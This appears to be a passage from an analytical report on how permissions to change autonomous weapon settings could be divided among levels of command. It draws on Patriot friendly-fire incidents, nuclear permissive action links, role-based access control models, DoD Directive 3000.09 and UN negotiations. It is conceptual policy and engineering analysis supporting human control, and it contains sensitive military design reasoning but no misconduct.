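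### The friendly aircraft of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A US F-16 pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, but nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US defense secretary, published a summary of its classified inquiry. Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. They were there to stop ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The system misclassified one of the two friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and the batteries were allowed to shoot at both types of missile. Tighter rules about aircraft would have made no difference,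 because the crews did not think they were firing at aircraft.

The inquiry identified three shortcomings. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air defence systems also shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion. Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software.

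Automatic operation made more sense for the war the designers had in mind, and the board acknowledged that it would be necessary in a heavy missile attack. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But those missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft. That is about one loss per 20,000 sorties, but it is two of the eleven targets Patriot fired at, or 18 per cent. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that the 18 per cent rate was the reason the head of the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of human performance.

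A battery had no good way to see that imbalance. Headquarters knew how many friendly aircraft were flying and how few missiles Iraq had left, so it was better placed to decide how much to automate, while the battery had to react in the time available. This suggests that a higher level should choose the default mode for a campaign and let the unit make it more restrictive.

The British case also involved a badly chosen setting. In its 2004 accident summary, the UK Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, covering many types of missile from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado without changing the rules of engagement, but they might also have let a real missile through.

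Scharre's account of the F/A-18 shootdown shows how two settings can interact. After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby so they could not fire. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on 2 April, a battalion officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently to prepare for a possible shot. The battery was still in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready. Each setting had seemed safe because of the other, and the officer seems not to have considered them together.

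The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army had already said in a July 2003 briefing that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had weakened (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). In December 2004 the U.S. Army said that it had modified hardware, changed software and updated its tactics and procedures.

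These changes returned more of the decision to the crew but would not necessarily have given it to a more senior commander. A crew with poor information and a minute to decide could still make the same mistake, so the board's other recommendations, on identification and information sharing, were probably at least as important.

### A code that blocks the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Without the right code, the arming circuits do not work, so the crew cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The unit may have the bomb, the aircraft and a trained crew, but a higher headquarters keeps the code until it gives the order. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

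The United States introduced these locks because it had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. American soldiers were supposed to keep custody of the weapons until the president released them. In late 1960, members of a congressional committee toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory. They saw allied fighter-bombers standing ready with nuclear bombs, and at one base the only visible American control was a young sentry with a rifle. The pilots could easily have broken the rule the sentry was enforcing. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory soon demonstrated an electromechanical lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such devices for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those in American hands.

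Other forces went without an equivalent lock for decades. The US Navy argued that a submarine at sea was hard for an outsider to seize and might be unable to receive a code in wartime. Several crew members had to cooperate to launch the missiles, but they needed nothing from outside to physically unlock them. The Navy finished changing this only in 1997, by putting a necessary key in a safe whose combination arrives with the launch order.

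British forces relied even more on trust. Until the WE.177 bomb left service in 1998, Royal Air Force crews armed it with a cylindrical key like one for a bicycle lock. British missile submarines still do not need a code from ashore to fire their missiles. The Royal Navy had objected to locks requiring such a code, partly because they would imply that senior officers might defy their orders. But these locks also guard against thieves, impostors and a single officer who has become unstable.

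#### Always and never

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when a legitimate authority orders its use and never works otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Almost every measure that helps meet one goal makes the other harder to meet. A code that stops a rogue crew also stops a loyal one if an attack has killed the people who hold the code or destroyed the radio link.

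One remedy is to give copies of the code to more people, or to hand them out early in a crisis. Each extra copy makes it more likely that the weapon will work after a surprise attack, but also that somebody will use it without authority. Sending the code with the order is less risky, but only while messages get through. No lock avoids this trade-off, though a government can decide which failure it fears more. The US government was most worried about unauthorised use where weapons were kept on foreign airfields, while the Navy's main concern was losing contact with submerged submarines.

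#### The disputed zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman, the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missile. Its code was part of the launch system rather than the warhead, so it was not strictly a PAL, but it had a similar purpose. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had pressed for it.

In 2004 Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command, which was in charge of the missiles, had installed the locks but set them all to eight zeros. Blair said the command was more worried about delay in wartime than about an unauthorised launch. According to him, the launch checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit, and the practice lasted until 1977. When Blair told McNamara, the former defence secretary was outraged and wanted to know who had authorised it.

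The Air Force denied the story a decade later, telling Congress in a reply that *Foreign Policy* reported in January 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair stood by his account. He had worked with the checklist himself, while the Air Force has access to records that the public has not seen, and the dispute remains unresolved. Nobody disputes that the headquarters that controlled the codes was technically able to do what Blair described. It could have obeyed an order to install locks and still left the missiles effectively unlocked.

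### Rules on paper and locks in hardware

An officer can break a written rule for good or bad reasons. If a battalion sets its Volcano to 48 hours without permission, the panel works normally, and the brigade may find out only when its own vehicles reach the mines. But a battalion commander who has lost contact can also lay the longer-lasting minefield to stop a tank attack, and explain afterwards. A hardware lock prevents both. Commanders have accepted such locks on nuclear weapons in Europe because one unauthorised explosion could be worse than almost any delay, but a minefield that lasts two days too long does not do enough harm to justify the same restriction.

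Codes are also less practical for settings that change often. A nuclear weapon is either released or not, and no president has ordered the use of one since 1945. Mine lifetimes and weapons control statuses may change several times in a day, and a separate code for each change would take up staff time and radio capacity needed for other work. An army can get some of the benefit of codes with less effort by limiting the equipment it hands out, as a brigade does when it issues only 4-hour shells.

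Mines already combine the two kinds of control. National policy and the mine's design set an outer limit that no unit can exceed, and the manual's rules divide the choices within that limit among levels of command. The battalion's munitions could work similarly. For example, the division could load a map that prevents them from attacking across the allied border, while the eastern edge of the square would remain an ordinary order that the battalion could ask by radio to change. The division would have to decide which boundaries need a hard lock.

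Software makes hard locks much easier to build than they were in 1962, since a program can check a user's rank or post before it accepts a new value. But the weakness in Blair's story remains. A headquarters that dislikes a lock and controls its unlock code can choose a trivial code or give the code to everybody, so the lock's effectiveness depends heavily on who holds the highest permissions.

Patriot revealed a different gap, which is that a lock covers only the setting it is attached to. If the division locked the target type at "armoured vehicles" and the recognition program mistook a tractor for a tank, the munition would attack the tractor while staying within the lock. To prevent that, the division would also have to control how closely an object must match before the program classifies it as armoured, a setting that may have seemed too technical to need a general's attention.

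## How would a permission system express these levels?

A program can check who is entering a value before accepting it. Many organisations do this with role-based access control, which assigns permissions to a post rather than to a named person. The US standards agency NIST traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by two of its researchers, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. The model comes from shared office computers, but it has many of the parts that a system of locked settings would need.

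### Users, roles and permissions

*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) starts with users, roles and permissions. An administrator assigns users and permissions to roles, and never gives a permission directly to a user. A user can hold several roles, and several users can share one. On logging in, a user activates some or all of their roles, and the session has all the permissions of the active roles.

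A permission can be very narrow. Sandhu and colleagues point out that an administrator of an accounting system should be able to let somebody credit an account without letting them debit it. A weapon could likewise have separate permissions for shrinking and enlarging the attack area. The battalion in the invented case might hold only the permission to shrink it.

Tying permissions to posts suits armed forces, where people change jobs often and may be killed. When someone changes jobs, an administrator moves them from one role to another. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) notes that without roles, the administrator would have to revoke every old permission and grant every new one separately. If the battalion's operations officer is wounded, a deputy who takes over the role can change the same settings and no others. The software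 may not detect that the officer has gone, though, a problem that Sandhu and colleagues raise for any rule that a role must have a minimum number of holders.

Most versions of the model add a role hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. For example, a specialist physician can do everything a physician can, and a physician can do everything a health-care provider can. Most versions also add constraints, conditions that the assignments must satisfy.

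Separation of duties is the best-known constraint. In one version, defined by Ferraiolo and colleagues, no user may hold *n* or more roles from a given set. If the set contains "requester" and "approver" and *n* is 2, nobody can approve their own request. This works only if each person uses only one account, which may be hard to ensure on a night shift in a small command post, where an officer might also be using a colleague's log-in.

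Sandhu and colleagues allow a user to be a robot, so a munition could have its own role, with permission to read its settings but not to change them. That would be one way to meet the UN draft's provision that a weapon should not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention.

### The restrict-only rule as a formula

Role-based permissions add up, so a captain with two active roles has the permissions of both. Under rules of engagement, however, a unit may do only what every commander above it allows. Roles would therefore determine who may make an entry on behalf of the division or the brigade, but the weapon would need a separate calculation to determine what those entries allow together.

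Suppose that each echelon enters a set of allowed values for a setting. Number the echelons from the top down, so that *A*₁ is the highest commander's set and *A*ₙ is the unit's own. The values that the unit may use are then:

*E* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so *E* contains only the values that appear in every set. Intersecting another set can remove values but can't add any, which is the restrict-only rule. Neither the American instruction nor the Sanremo Handbook puts the rule in mathematical form.

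Suppose the corps limits a munition's search time after launch to 60 minutes, the division to 45 and the brigade to 30. Each level allows any time from zero up to its own limit, so the intersection runs from zero to 30 minutes, the smallest of the three limits.

| What happens | Corps | Division | Brigade | Battalion | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits as first issued | 60 | 45 | 30 | – | 30 |
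| Battalion enters 90 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Battalion enters 20 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Division lifts its limit | 60 | – | 30 | – | 30 |
| Brigade lifts its limit | 60 | 45 | – | – | 45 |
| Corps cuts its limit to 25 | 25 | 45 | 30 | – | 25 |

The battalion's entry of 90 minutes and the division's decision to lift its limit both have no effect, because the brigade's limit is lower. If the battalion wants 40 minutes, only the brigade has to agree. For 50 minutes, the brigade and the division must both agree, and for 90 the corps must agree too. A battalion that did not know this might ask only the division, wait for its approval and then find that its munitions still stop at 30 minutes. Software could prevent the wasted request by listing the echelons whose limits are below the time the battalion wants.

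The designer also has to decide whether the program should refuse the battalion's entry of 90 minutes or store it and apply 30 for the time being. Storing it seems dangerous. The battalion might enter 90 on Monday and forget about it. If the three higher echelons then lifted their limits on Thursday to help another unit, the battalion's munitions would search for 90 minutes, although nobody had considered that day whether they should. If the program had refused the entry, the battalion would have had to ask for the extra time again, based on Thursday's situation.

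The same calculation works for areas and target lists. If the battalion draws a rectangle that extends 300 metres past the division's eastern edge, its munitions can attack only where the two areas overlap, so they still can't attack the tank. If the division allows tanks and rocket launchers and the brigade allows rocket launchers and radars, the munitions can attack only rocket launchers. If the two lists have nothing in common, the munitions have no permitted target. That is probably safer than permitting too many targets, but a unit might discover the problem only when it is under attack, so the program should warn whoever enters the second list.

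### What an empty field means

The dashes in the table are based on the assumption that an echelon that has entered nothing allows everything. This follows the American default for rules of engagement and is equivalent to "allow unless denied" in software.

The Sanremo default becomes "deny unless allowed", so an empty field is an empty set, and its intersection with any other set is empty. A division that deleted its 45-minute limit would therefore ground the munitions instead of leaving them with a 30-minute limit. To lift its limit, the division would have to enter an explicit permission, such as "no limit from this headquarters". Similarly, in the handbook's messages, a ship cannot act on a new authorisation until the operation's commander has passed it on.

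In the role-based access control model that Sandhu and colleagues describe, permissions are always positive, so a user can do only what some role grants, and a designer has to express a prohibition as a constraint. The Sanremo approach therefore converts fairly directly. For the American approach, the designer would grant everything and then subtract whatever higher commanders have reserved. But no programmer can list "any lawful weapon or tactic", since what is lawful depends on the circumstances. For a munition, "everything" would have to mean the range of values that its makers have tested and the defence ministry has approved.

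One weapon could use both defaults. A blank area might mean the munition may not attack anywhere, while a blank search time might mean it may search until it is low on fuel.

### Three permissions for one change

Requesting, authorising and implementing a change can become separate permissions. In the invented case, the battalion wants to move the eastern edge by 300 metres, and the brigade has copied the division's edge into its own entry. The change could go as follows:

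1. The battalion's operations officer has permission to **request**. This creates a message and alters no setting.
2. An officer at division has permission to **authorise**. This enlarges the area in the division's entry.
3. The brigade commander has permission to **implement**. This enlarges the area in the brigade's entry, by the full 300 metres or by less.

The formula separates authorisation from implementation. After the second step, the division allows the larger area but the brigade does not, so the boundary in force is unchanged. The brigade commander can still add a condition or refuse, as in the Sanremo messages.

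Role-based access control would stop the battalion's officer from approving the request, but it would not enforce the order of the steps. Sandhu and colleagues exclude sequences of steps from their model, and give the example of a purchase requisition that must pass through several stages before anybody issues a purchase order. Designers can add controls on sequence on top of the model. For the munitions, an extra program would have to check that each authorisation answers an open request and that nobody has altered the boundary since the battalion sent it.

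Sandhu and colleagues also leave out duties, which are things the holder of a role must do. Rules of engagement contain several. For example, an American commander who narrows approved rules must then notify the Secretary of Defense. Software could easily send the notice automatically, but a table of permissions cannot record the obligation to send it.

### Who may change the permissions?

The locks would be useless if the battalion's operations officer could join the division's role and approve the request from there. Sandhu and colleagues therefore propose a second set of roles, for administrators, whose permissions cover only the access system. If nobody may hold both kinds of role, an administrator can give a colonel the power to widen an attack area but can't widen it personally.

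Each administrator's authority should also be limited. For instance, one administrator might be able to add people to a single role, while only the chief security officer can remove them. Such constraints let the chief set the limits and leave daily work to others, much as a defence minister does with rules of engagement.

Crampton and Loizou, in *Administrative Scope*, derive these territories from the hierarchy itself. A role may administer a lower role only if every path upwards from the lower role passes through it. In their notation, the scope of role *r* is:

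*S*(*r*) = {*s* ∈ *R* : *s* ≤ *r*, ↑*s* \ ↑*r* ⊆ ↓*r*}

Here *R* is the set of all roles, ↑*s* means *s* and everything above it, ↓*r* means *r* and everything below it, and the backslash means "leaving out". A role *s* is in the scope of *r* if *s* is *r* itself or a role below it, and every role above *s*, other than *r*, is either above or below *r*. This is meant to stop an administrator from making a change that spreads, through inheritance, into a part of the organisation that somebody else runs.

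If the battalion belongs only to its brigade, every path upwards from the battalion passes through the brigade, so the brigade can administer the battalion's roles. If the battalion also answers to a temporary task force, one path avoids the brigade, and only a commander above both the brigade and the task force can administer those roles. A contingent in a multinational force answers to the coalition's commander and to its own government. Nobody is above both, so no superior could administer the contingent's roles. The coalition would need a separate hierarchy for each authority, although the formula could still combine the limits they set.

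Mathematics also limits how well anyone can check such a system. The "safety problem" is to determine whether, from a given starting point, a particular user could ever obtain a particular permission through a series of permitted changes. Crampton and Loizou cite two independent proofs that this problem is undecidable for the 1996 model once it includes administrative permissions, which means that no program can solve it correctly for every possible configuration. But if an army fixes its users, roles and permissions before an operation and lets nobody create new ones, the number of possible arrangements is finite, and a program can in principle check them all. This is a good reason to keep the list of roles short, since fewer roles mean fewer arrangements to check.

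### Generals who reach past colonels

A problem with copying the chain of command into the role hierarchy, with the division's role above the brigade's and the brigade's above the battalion's, is that the division would inherit the permission to edit the brigade's entry.

Suppose the brigade set its 30-minute limit because its helicopters will need the airspace afterwards. With inheritance, an officer at division who wants 45 minutes could open the brigade's entry and change it, and the munitions would still be circling when the helicopters arrived. The division can already tighten a limit through its own entry, so inheritance adds only the ability to loosen a limit that somebody else has set, perhaps for a reason the division doesn't know.

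A general is entitled to overrule a colonel. If the general orders the brigade to lift its limit, instead of changing the setting without telling the colonel, the colonel has a chance to mention the helicopters.

Large organisations handle delegation differently, according to Moffett and Lupu (1999), in *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control*. A manager who delegates a task gives up the direct power to do it, but can take the task back, and checks the work through supervision and review. They therefore consider the inheritance of permissions inappropriate for a hierarchy of supervision. In its place they suggest rules for delegating:

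- People can delegate only activities for which they are responsible.
- Once they have delegated an activity, they can neither perform it themselves nor delegate it to anybody else until they revoke the first delegation.
- An organisation may also require that they delegate only to their own subordinates, or only to immediate ones.

Under such rules, the division would have to revoke the brigade's control of the time limit before changing the brigade's entry, and the brigade would see the revocation. The rules need some adjustment for armed forces, since a division that delegates the choice of a time limit still wants to keep its own ceiling of 45 minutes and let the brigade choose only below it.

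Sandhu and colleagues had already proposed another remedy, the private role, whose permissions senior roles do not inherit. The brigade's right to edit its entry could be assigned to such a role. Moffett and Lupu object that private roles increase the number of roles and complicate the hierarchy. With four echelons and a few dozen settings, the extra complexity might be tolerable, but it would make the system harder to check.

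Moffett and Lupu accept upward inheritance for reading finished documents, and a general could likewise read every setting below without needing permission to edit them. They also allow inheritance by one level when somebody is suddenly absent, with a review afterwards, which is close to an emergency override.

### Settings that are neither strict nor loose

A shorter time limit is stricter than a longer one, and a smaller area is stricter than a larger one that contains it. Many settings cannot be ranked this way. A munition that loses its radio link might fly home, keep circling or land, and none of these is clearly the cautious choice. Flying home could lead the enemy to the launch site, circling could put the munition in the way of friendly aircraft, and landing could leave live explosive in a field.

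Commanders can cross options off a list without ranking them, so the formula still gives an answer, but it may be a bad one. Suppose the division allows all three responses. The brigade removes flying home because its launch site is crowded, and the battalion then removes circling because its mortars are firing through the same airspace. Both have obeyed the restrict-only rule, but the munitions will now land in fields, which no commander chose. For a setting like this, it would be better to let one echelon choose the value and allow the others only to object.

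Other settings can be ordered by strictness, but a higher number is not always stricter. A munition might be set to attack only if its confidence that an object is a tank is at least 90 per cent, and to break off if its confidence that it has detected a bus reaches 60 per cent. Raising the first threshold makes the weapon more cautious, but raising the second makes it less cautious. If the program treated a higher threshold as stricter in both cases, a battalion could weaken the protection for buses while appearing to tighten its rules. Somebody who understands the weapon has to mark which direction is stricter for each setting before any lock can work.

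### Settings that work against each other

Tightening one setting can weaken the limit set by another. The division has twelve munitions searching 25 square kilometres, or about one for every two square kilometres. If the brigade cuts the area to 5 square kilometres but keeps all twelve munitions, there are more than two for every square kilometre. A farm inside the smaller area then has about five times as many munitions near it as before.

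A minimum altitude can have a similar effect. It keeps munitions away from friendly helicopters, but a camera captures less detail from higher up, so the munition may be worse at distinguishing a tank from a tractor. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had the same kind of problem with its standby launchers and automatic mode.

Applying the formula to each setting separately permits every combination of individually permitted values. Ten settings with two permitted values each give 1,024 combinations, and no headquarters will examine them all. In principle, commanders could instead issue sets of allowed combinations, and the intersection of those sets would exclude any combination that even one commander had not accepted. In practice, they would have to write constraints against the combinations that worry them. For example, a constraint for a Patriot battery might stop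 anybody from readying the launchers while the battery is in automatic mode. This method misses any dangerous combination that nobody has thought of.

### What engineers have designed and tested

Tony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, has proposed limiting what each part of a control hierarchy may do. His proposal builds on 4D/RCS, a reference architecture for unmanned vehicles that models a chain of command from senior headquarters down to the vehicle's motors. Each position in the hierarchy is a node, which can be a person or a machine. A node has an "authorised power", meaning the set of actions it may take without referring to the node above, and it may take no other actions.

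A node predicts the results of its possible plans and ranks them. It then checks whether its preferred plan is within its authorised power. If not, it tries another, and if no permitted plan is left, it carries out a fail-safe action and informs its superior. A learning algorithm can suggest plans inside a node, but its suggestions must pass the same check.

These limits apply to actions, whereas a locked setting limits the right to change a value. The limits can cover settings too if changing a setting counts as an action. A battalion node without the power to enlarge an area would then have to refer the change to its superior. Each node has only one superior, which avoids the problem of the battalion with two superiors. Engineers have run the underlying architecture on ground vehicles crossing rough terrain. Gillespie has used the limits on authority mainly as a method of analysis, in cases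 that include a pilot about to release a weapon and a robot caring for an elderly person at home.

Some designs concentrate on the orders that people give in advance. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes authorising a system's actions before deployment through "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care. A project by the US Naval Postgraduate School and the arms manufacturer Raytheon got further towards working software. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes the project's mission orders, which both a commander and a robot can read and a computer can check before the mission starts.

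Planners break a mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an "exception", such as the breach of an ethical constraint, and the result determines the next phase. Planners then write the order in a structured language and check it for contradictions with standard logic tools. The same kind of check could detect when two target lists have no targets in common. The school's researchers had earlier tested every possible mission outcome for an underwater vehicle called Aries, which was feasible because the mission logic had a finite number of states. Constraints between a weapon's settings could perhaps be tested similarly if each setting has only a few values.

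Brutzman and colleagues worked with four naval scenarios: recovering a sailor who fell overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates, and dealing with a decoy. In the decoy scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals. If the order tells a swarm of robots to react at once, they attack the hospital ship, which is a war crime. The more careful order requires a human to confirm what the ship is and authorise lethal force. At the time of the report, the team had simulated an eight-phase version of the sailor's rescue and still wanted demonstrations of the full method for all the missions.

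The project also covered digital signatures, which let a vehicle confirm who issued an order and that nobody has altered it. With them, a munition could accept a change to the division's entry only from the division. Brutzman and colleagues call the combination of signing, encryption and compression "partially demonstrated". Their scenarios involve a commander and an unmanned vehicle, so they do not test what happens when a corps, a division and a brigade each set a different limit.

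A lost message can matter as much as a forged one. Brutzman and colleagues warn that missing even one may invalidate everything a vehicle does afterwards, particularly if the message concerned a human permission. If a munition's permitted area is a locked setting and a message narrowing it never arrives, the munition may attack somewhere its commanders have just closed, whereas losing a message that widens the area leaves the narrower limits in place and may cause it to miss a target. Brutzman and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of every message sent and received, so that a munition could detect a gap. It could then fall back on its tightest recent limits, though the record would not help while it was out of contact.

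There is no public evidence that any fielded weapon locks its software settings by level of command. Neither the coded locks on nuclear weapons nor a brigade's choice of which mine shells to issue gives each level its own entry for the same setting. Such a system could exist, and an army that had built one would have good reason to keep it secret. An enemy who learned that a munition could not cross a certain line without a general's approval would know to keep its tanks beyond that line.

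## Which settings could a field unit be left to change?

An army that wanted to build such a system would have to decide, one setting at a time, which echelon may loosen it. No public document does this for an autonomous weapon. Older practice with rules of engagement, mines and nuclear locks suggests five questions that a staff could ask about each setting:

1. Would the change take the weapon outside what engineers have tested and lawyers have reviewed?
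2. Can the change only narrow the use of force?
3. Which echelon knows most about whatever the setting depends on?
4. How quickly must the setting change?
5. How bad would a mistake be, and could anybody undo it?

If the answer to question 1 is yes, no field commander should make the change. If the munition has never been tested on lorries, for example, the division's general knows no better than the battalion commander how often it would confuse an army lorry with a baker's van. The request has to go back to the people who test and approve weapons. The other questions help to decide which commander should make the change, and their answers can conflict.

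A change that can only narrow the use of force should normally stay with the unit, as it does under rules of engagement. The usual drawback is that a munition passes over a target it could have attacked, which can still be serious. A battalion that shrinks its area to protect a patrol may open a gap that the brigade was relying on the munitions to cover, so the program should notify the brigade of the change. Question 2 cannot be answered for settings that have no stricter option, such as what a munition does when it loses its radio link.

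Permission to change a setting probably belongs with the echelon that knows why the setting has its present value. Higher headquarters often know things that a unit does not, but a battalion knows best where its own soldiers are and whether its launch site is safe.

How fast a setting must change should be compared with how long a request takes. If a tank stays in place for ten minutes and the division needs twenty to answer, keeping the setting at division amounts to a refusal. But the unit does not need full control of a setting that must change fast. A division could approve two values in advance and let the battalion switch between them, much as Aegis crews write their doctrine statements days ahead.

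The harm from a mistake depends on how many munitions use the setting, what else is in the area, and whether anyone can recall them. The US Army's 1998 table for scatterable mines let lower-level commanders approve minefields that would self-destruct sooner. A division might likewise let a battalion extend the search time of a munition that the battalion can recall by radio, but not of one that will fly out of radio range.

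### How far down should authority go?

Deveraux addresses a similar question, proposing to share the authority to launch weapons among levels of command from joint task forces down to battalions. That authority would vary by theatre and by weapon, as it already does for scatterable mines and for the Army Tactical Missile System, a long-range missile. Deveraux concedes that reserving every launch decision for the secretary or a combatant commander would be easy, but warns that this would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" and limit its use.

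The warning applies even more strongly to settings, because a unit may need to change them several times during a mission that it launches only once. If moving an edge always required a four-star officer, the battalion's munitions would be useful only in situations that a distant staff had foreseen. But a bad setting, unlike a launch, can affect every later mission until somebody notices it, which is a reason to put an expiry time on delegated authority over a setting.

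Deveraux also considers department-wide limits on targets, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. A stricter rule allowing only unmistakable targets, such as tracked vehicles and air defence systems, would calm most critics but make the weapons much less useful. Deveraux therefore prefers to forbid specific actions and leave the rest to commanders, who would refine the target list for each phase of an operation. The model is the attack-guidance matrix, which artillery staffs use to give instructions by phase and type of munition.

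Orders would also name the circumstances that justify using the weapons, such as jammed communications, a lack of air support or extreme danger to the unit. A permission system could let the battalion widen a setting only while one of these circumstances applies. Deveraux's plan would require operators to hold a formal qualification, which software could check along with their post.

*Machines Under Command*, an essay in the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine The American Mind, would put most of this into one familiar order, the weapons control status. The responsible commander would set a status for each autonomous system, according to how hard it is to tell targets from everything else. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian shipping, the status could be "tight" or even "free". In central Tehran it would be "hold", and a person would have to authorise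 each attack. The essay argues that a status is "a decision with a name and an owner", and that armed forces already trust commanders to make this choice for human crews.

A single order is quicker to give over a radio than ten separate settings. The proposal is less clear about who decides that an environment is simple. If the officer who classifies the ground also picks the status, the classification hardly restrains that officer. To avoid this, the division could classify the ground in advance and let the battalion choose any status the classification allows.

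"Free" is also much riskier on land than in the air. Most of what a munition detects over farmland is neither friendly nor hostile, so permission to attack anything not identified as friendly would cover tractors, buses and sheds. A soldier under the same order can still decline to shoot at a bus, but a munition will attack one unless somebody has set it not to.

Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity in 2021, thought that traditional rules of engagement could cope with autonomous weapons. But some customisation "may eventually become necessary", with rules written for the weapon instead of its operator. Existing rules sometimes mention particular weapons, but they regulate when forces may use a weapon and with what effects, and leave its operation to training. For example, a directive may forbid unobserved artillery fire, but it doesn't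 tell the gunners how to aim. A rule for an autonomous weapon would be harder to separate from the weapon's operation, because the value a commander enters is both the rule and an instruction to the machine.

Separate rules for every weapon could become unmanageable. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Most of the rules would have to be written in the same terms for all weapons, using areas, times and target types. Confidence thresholds are an exception, because 90 per cent confidence in one manufacturer's program may not mean the same as 90 per cent in another's.

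### The outer limits in US policy

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 already sets some limits that no unit may loosen. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive does not require the weapon to self-destruct or return to base when no guidance arrives, although Deveraux reads it that way.

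The directive does not specify which commander's intentions count. If the division intends to confine the weapon to one square and the battalion to a larger one, a weapon confined to either would seem to comply. Under the restrict-only rule, the smaller square would apply.

Designers must also protect the hardware and software against tampering, as strongly as the possible consequences of interference by "unauthorized parties" warrant. The drafters were probably thinking mainly of enemy hackers, but an operator who moves a boundary that the division has locked also acts without authority. The directive therefore gives some support to locks against a weapon's own users, although it does not require them.

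Its rules require a new senior review of a modified weapon only if the weapon's operating environment, targets or other features "substantially differ" from what officials approved before. In that review, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before development and again before the weapon enters service. Smaller changes can still need new tests to confirm that they have not weakened safety features. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who is far above any battalion, can waive the senior review.

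What counts as a new operating environment depends on the word "substantially". Moving the battalion's square 300 metres across similar fields would hardly count, but moving it over a town might. Leaving it in place until snow covers the fields might also count, even though nobody has changed a setting. The directive therefore also requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for more testing.

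Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include operator-supervised systems that protect a base, a ship or a crewed vehicle against fast or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects, not people. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies such a weapon beyond the exemption without approval. A unit would therefore need approval to widen a missile interceptor's settings so that it also searched for launchers to attack. The directive does not apply to mines, so it does not change the rules on their lifetimes.

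The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June the White House gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has since issued it. The presidential memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Permissions by level of command would fit that aim, but the memorandum does not mention them.

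A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what the department would do if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' scope for judgement. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and the department to collect reports of failures and near misses. A headquarters could use these records to see how often a setting had almost caused a wrongful strike. But the Pentagon's budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational test office, which would have to check the weapons.

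CSIS wants the directive to treat the software that assigns targets to many drones as an autonomous weapon in its own right. A lock on target types needs to cover this software. Otherwise, a battalion that cannot add lorries to a munition's target list could still attack a lorry by relabelling it as an armoured vehicle in the software.

### The limits under discussion at the UN

The UN expert group's draft text sets four limits, on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Each corresponds to a setting on the battalion's munitions, so the four could serve as the minimum for any permission system. The group's 2023 report, which Deveraux quotes, had already called for limits on targets and on the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of a weapon's operation.

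The draft remains non-binding. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. More than 100 states had pressed for new law before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, but the conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to a Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the parties asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument when the session ended on 21 November.

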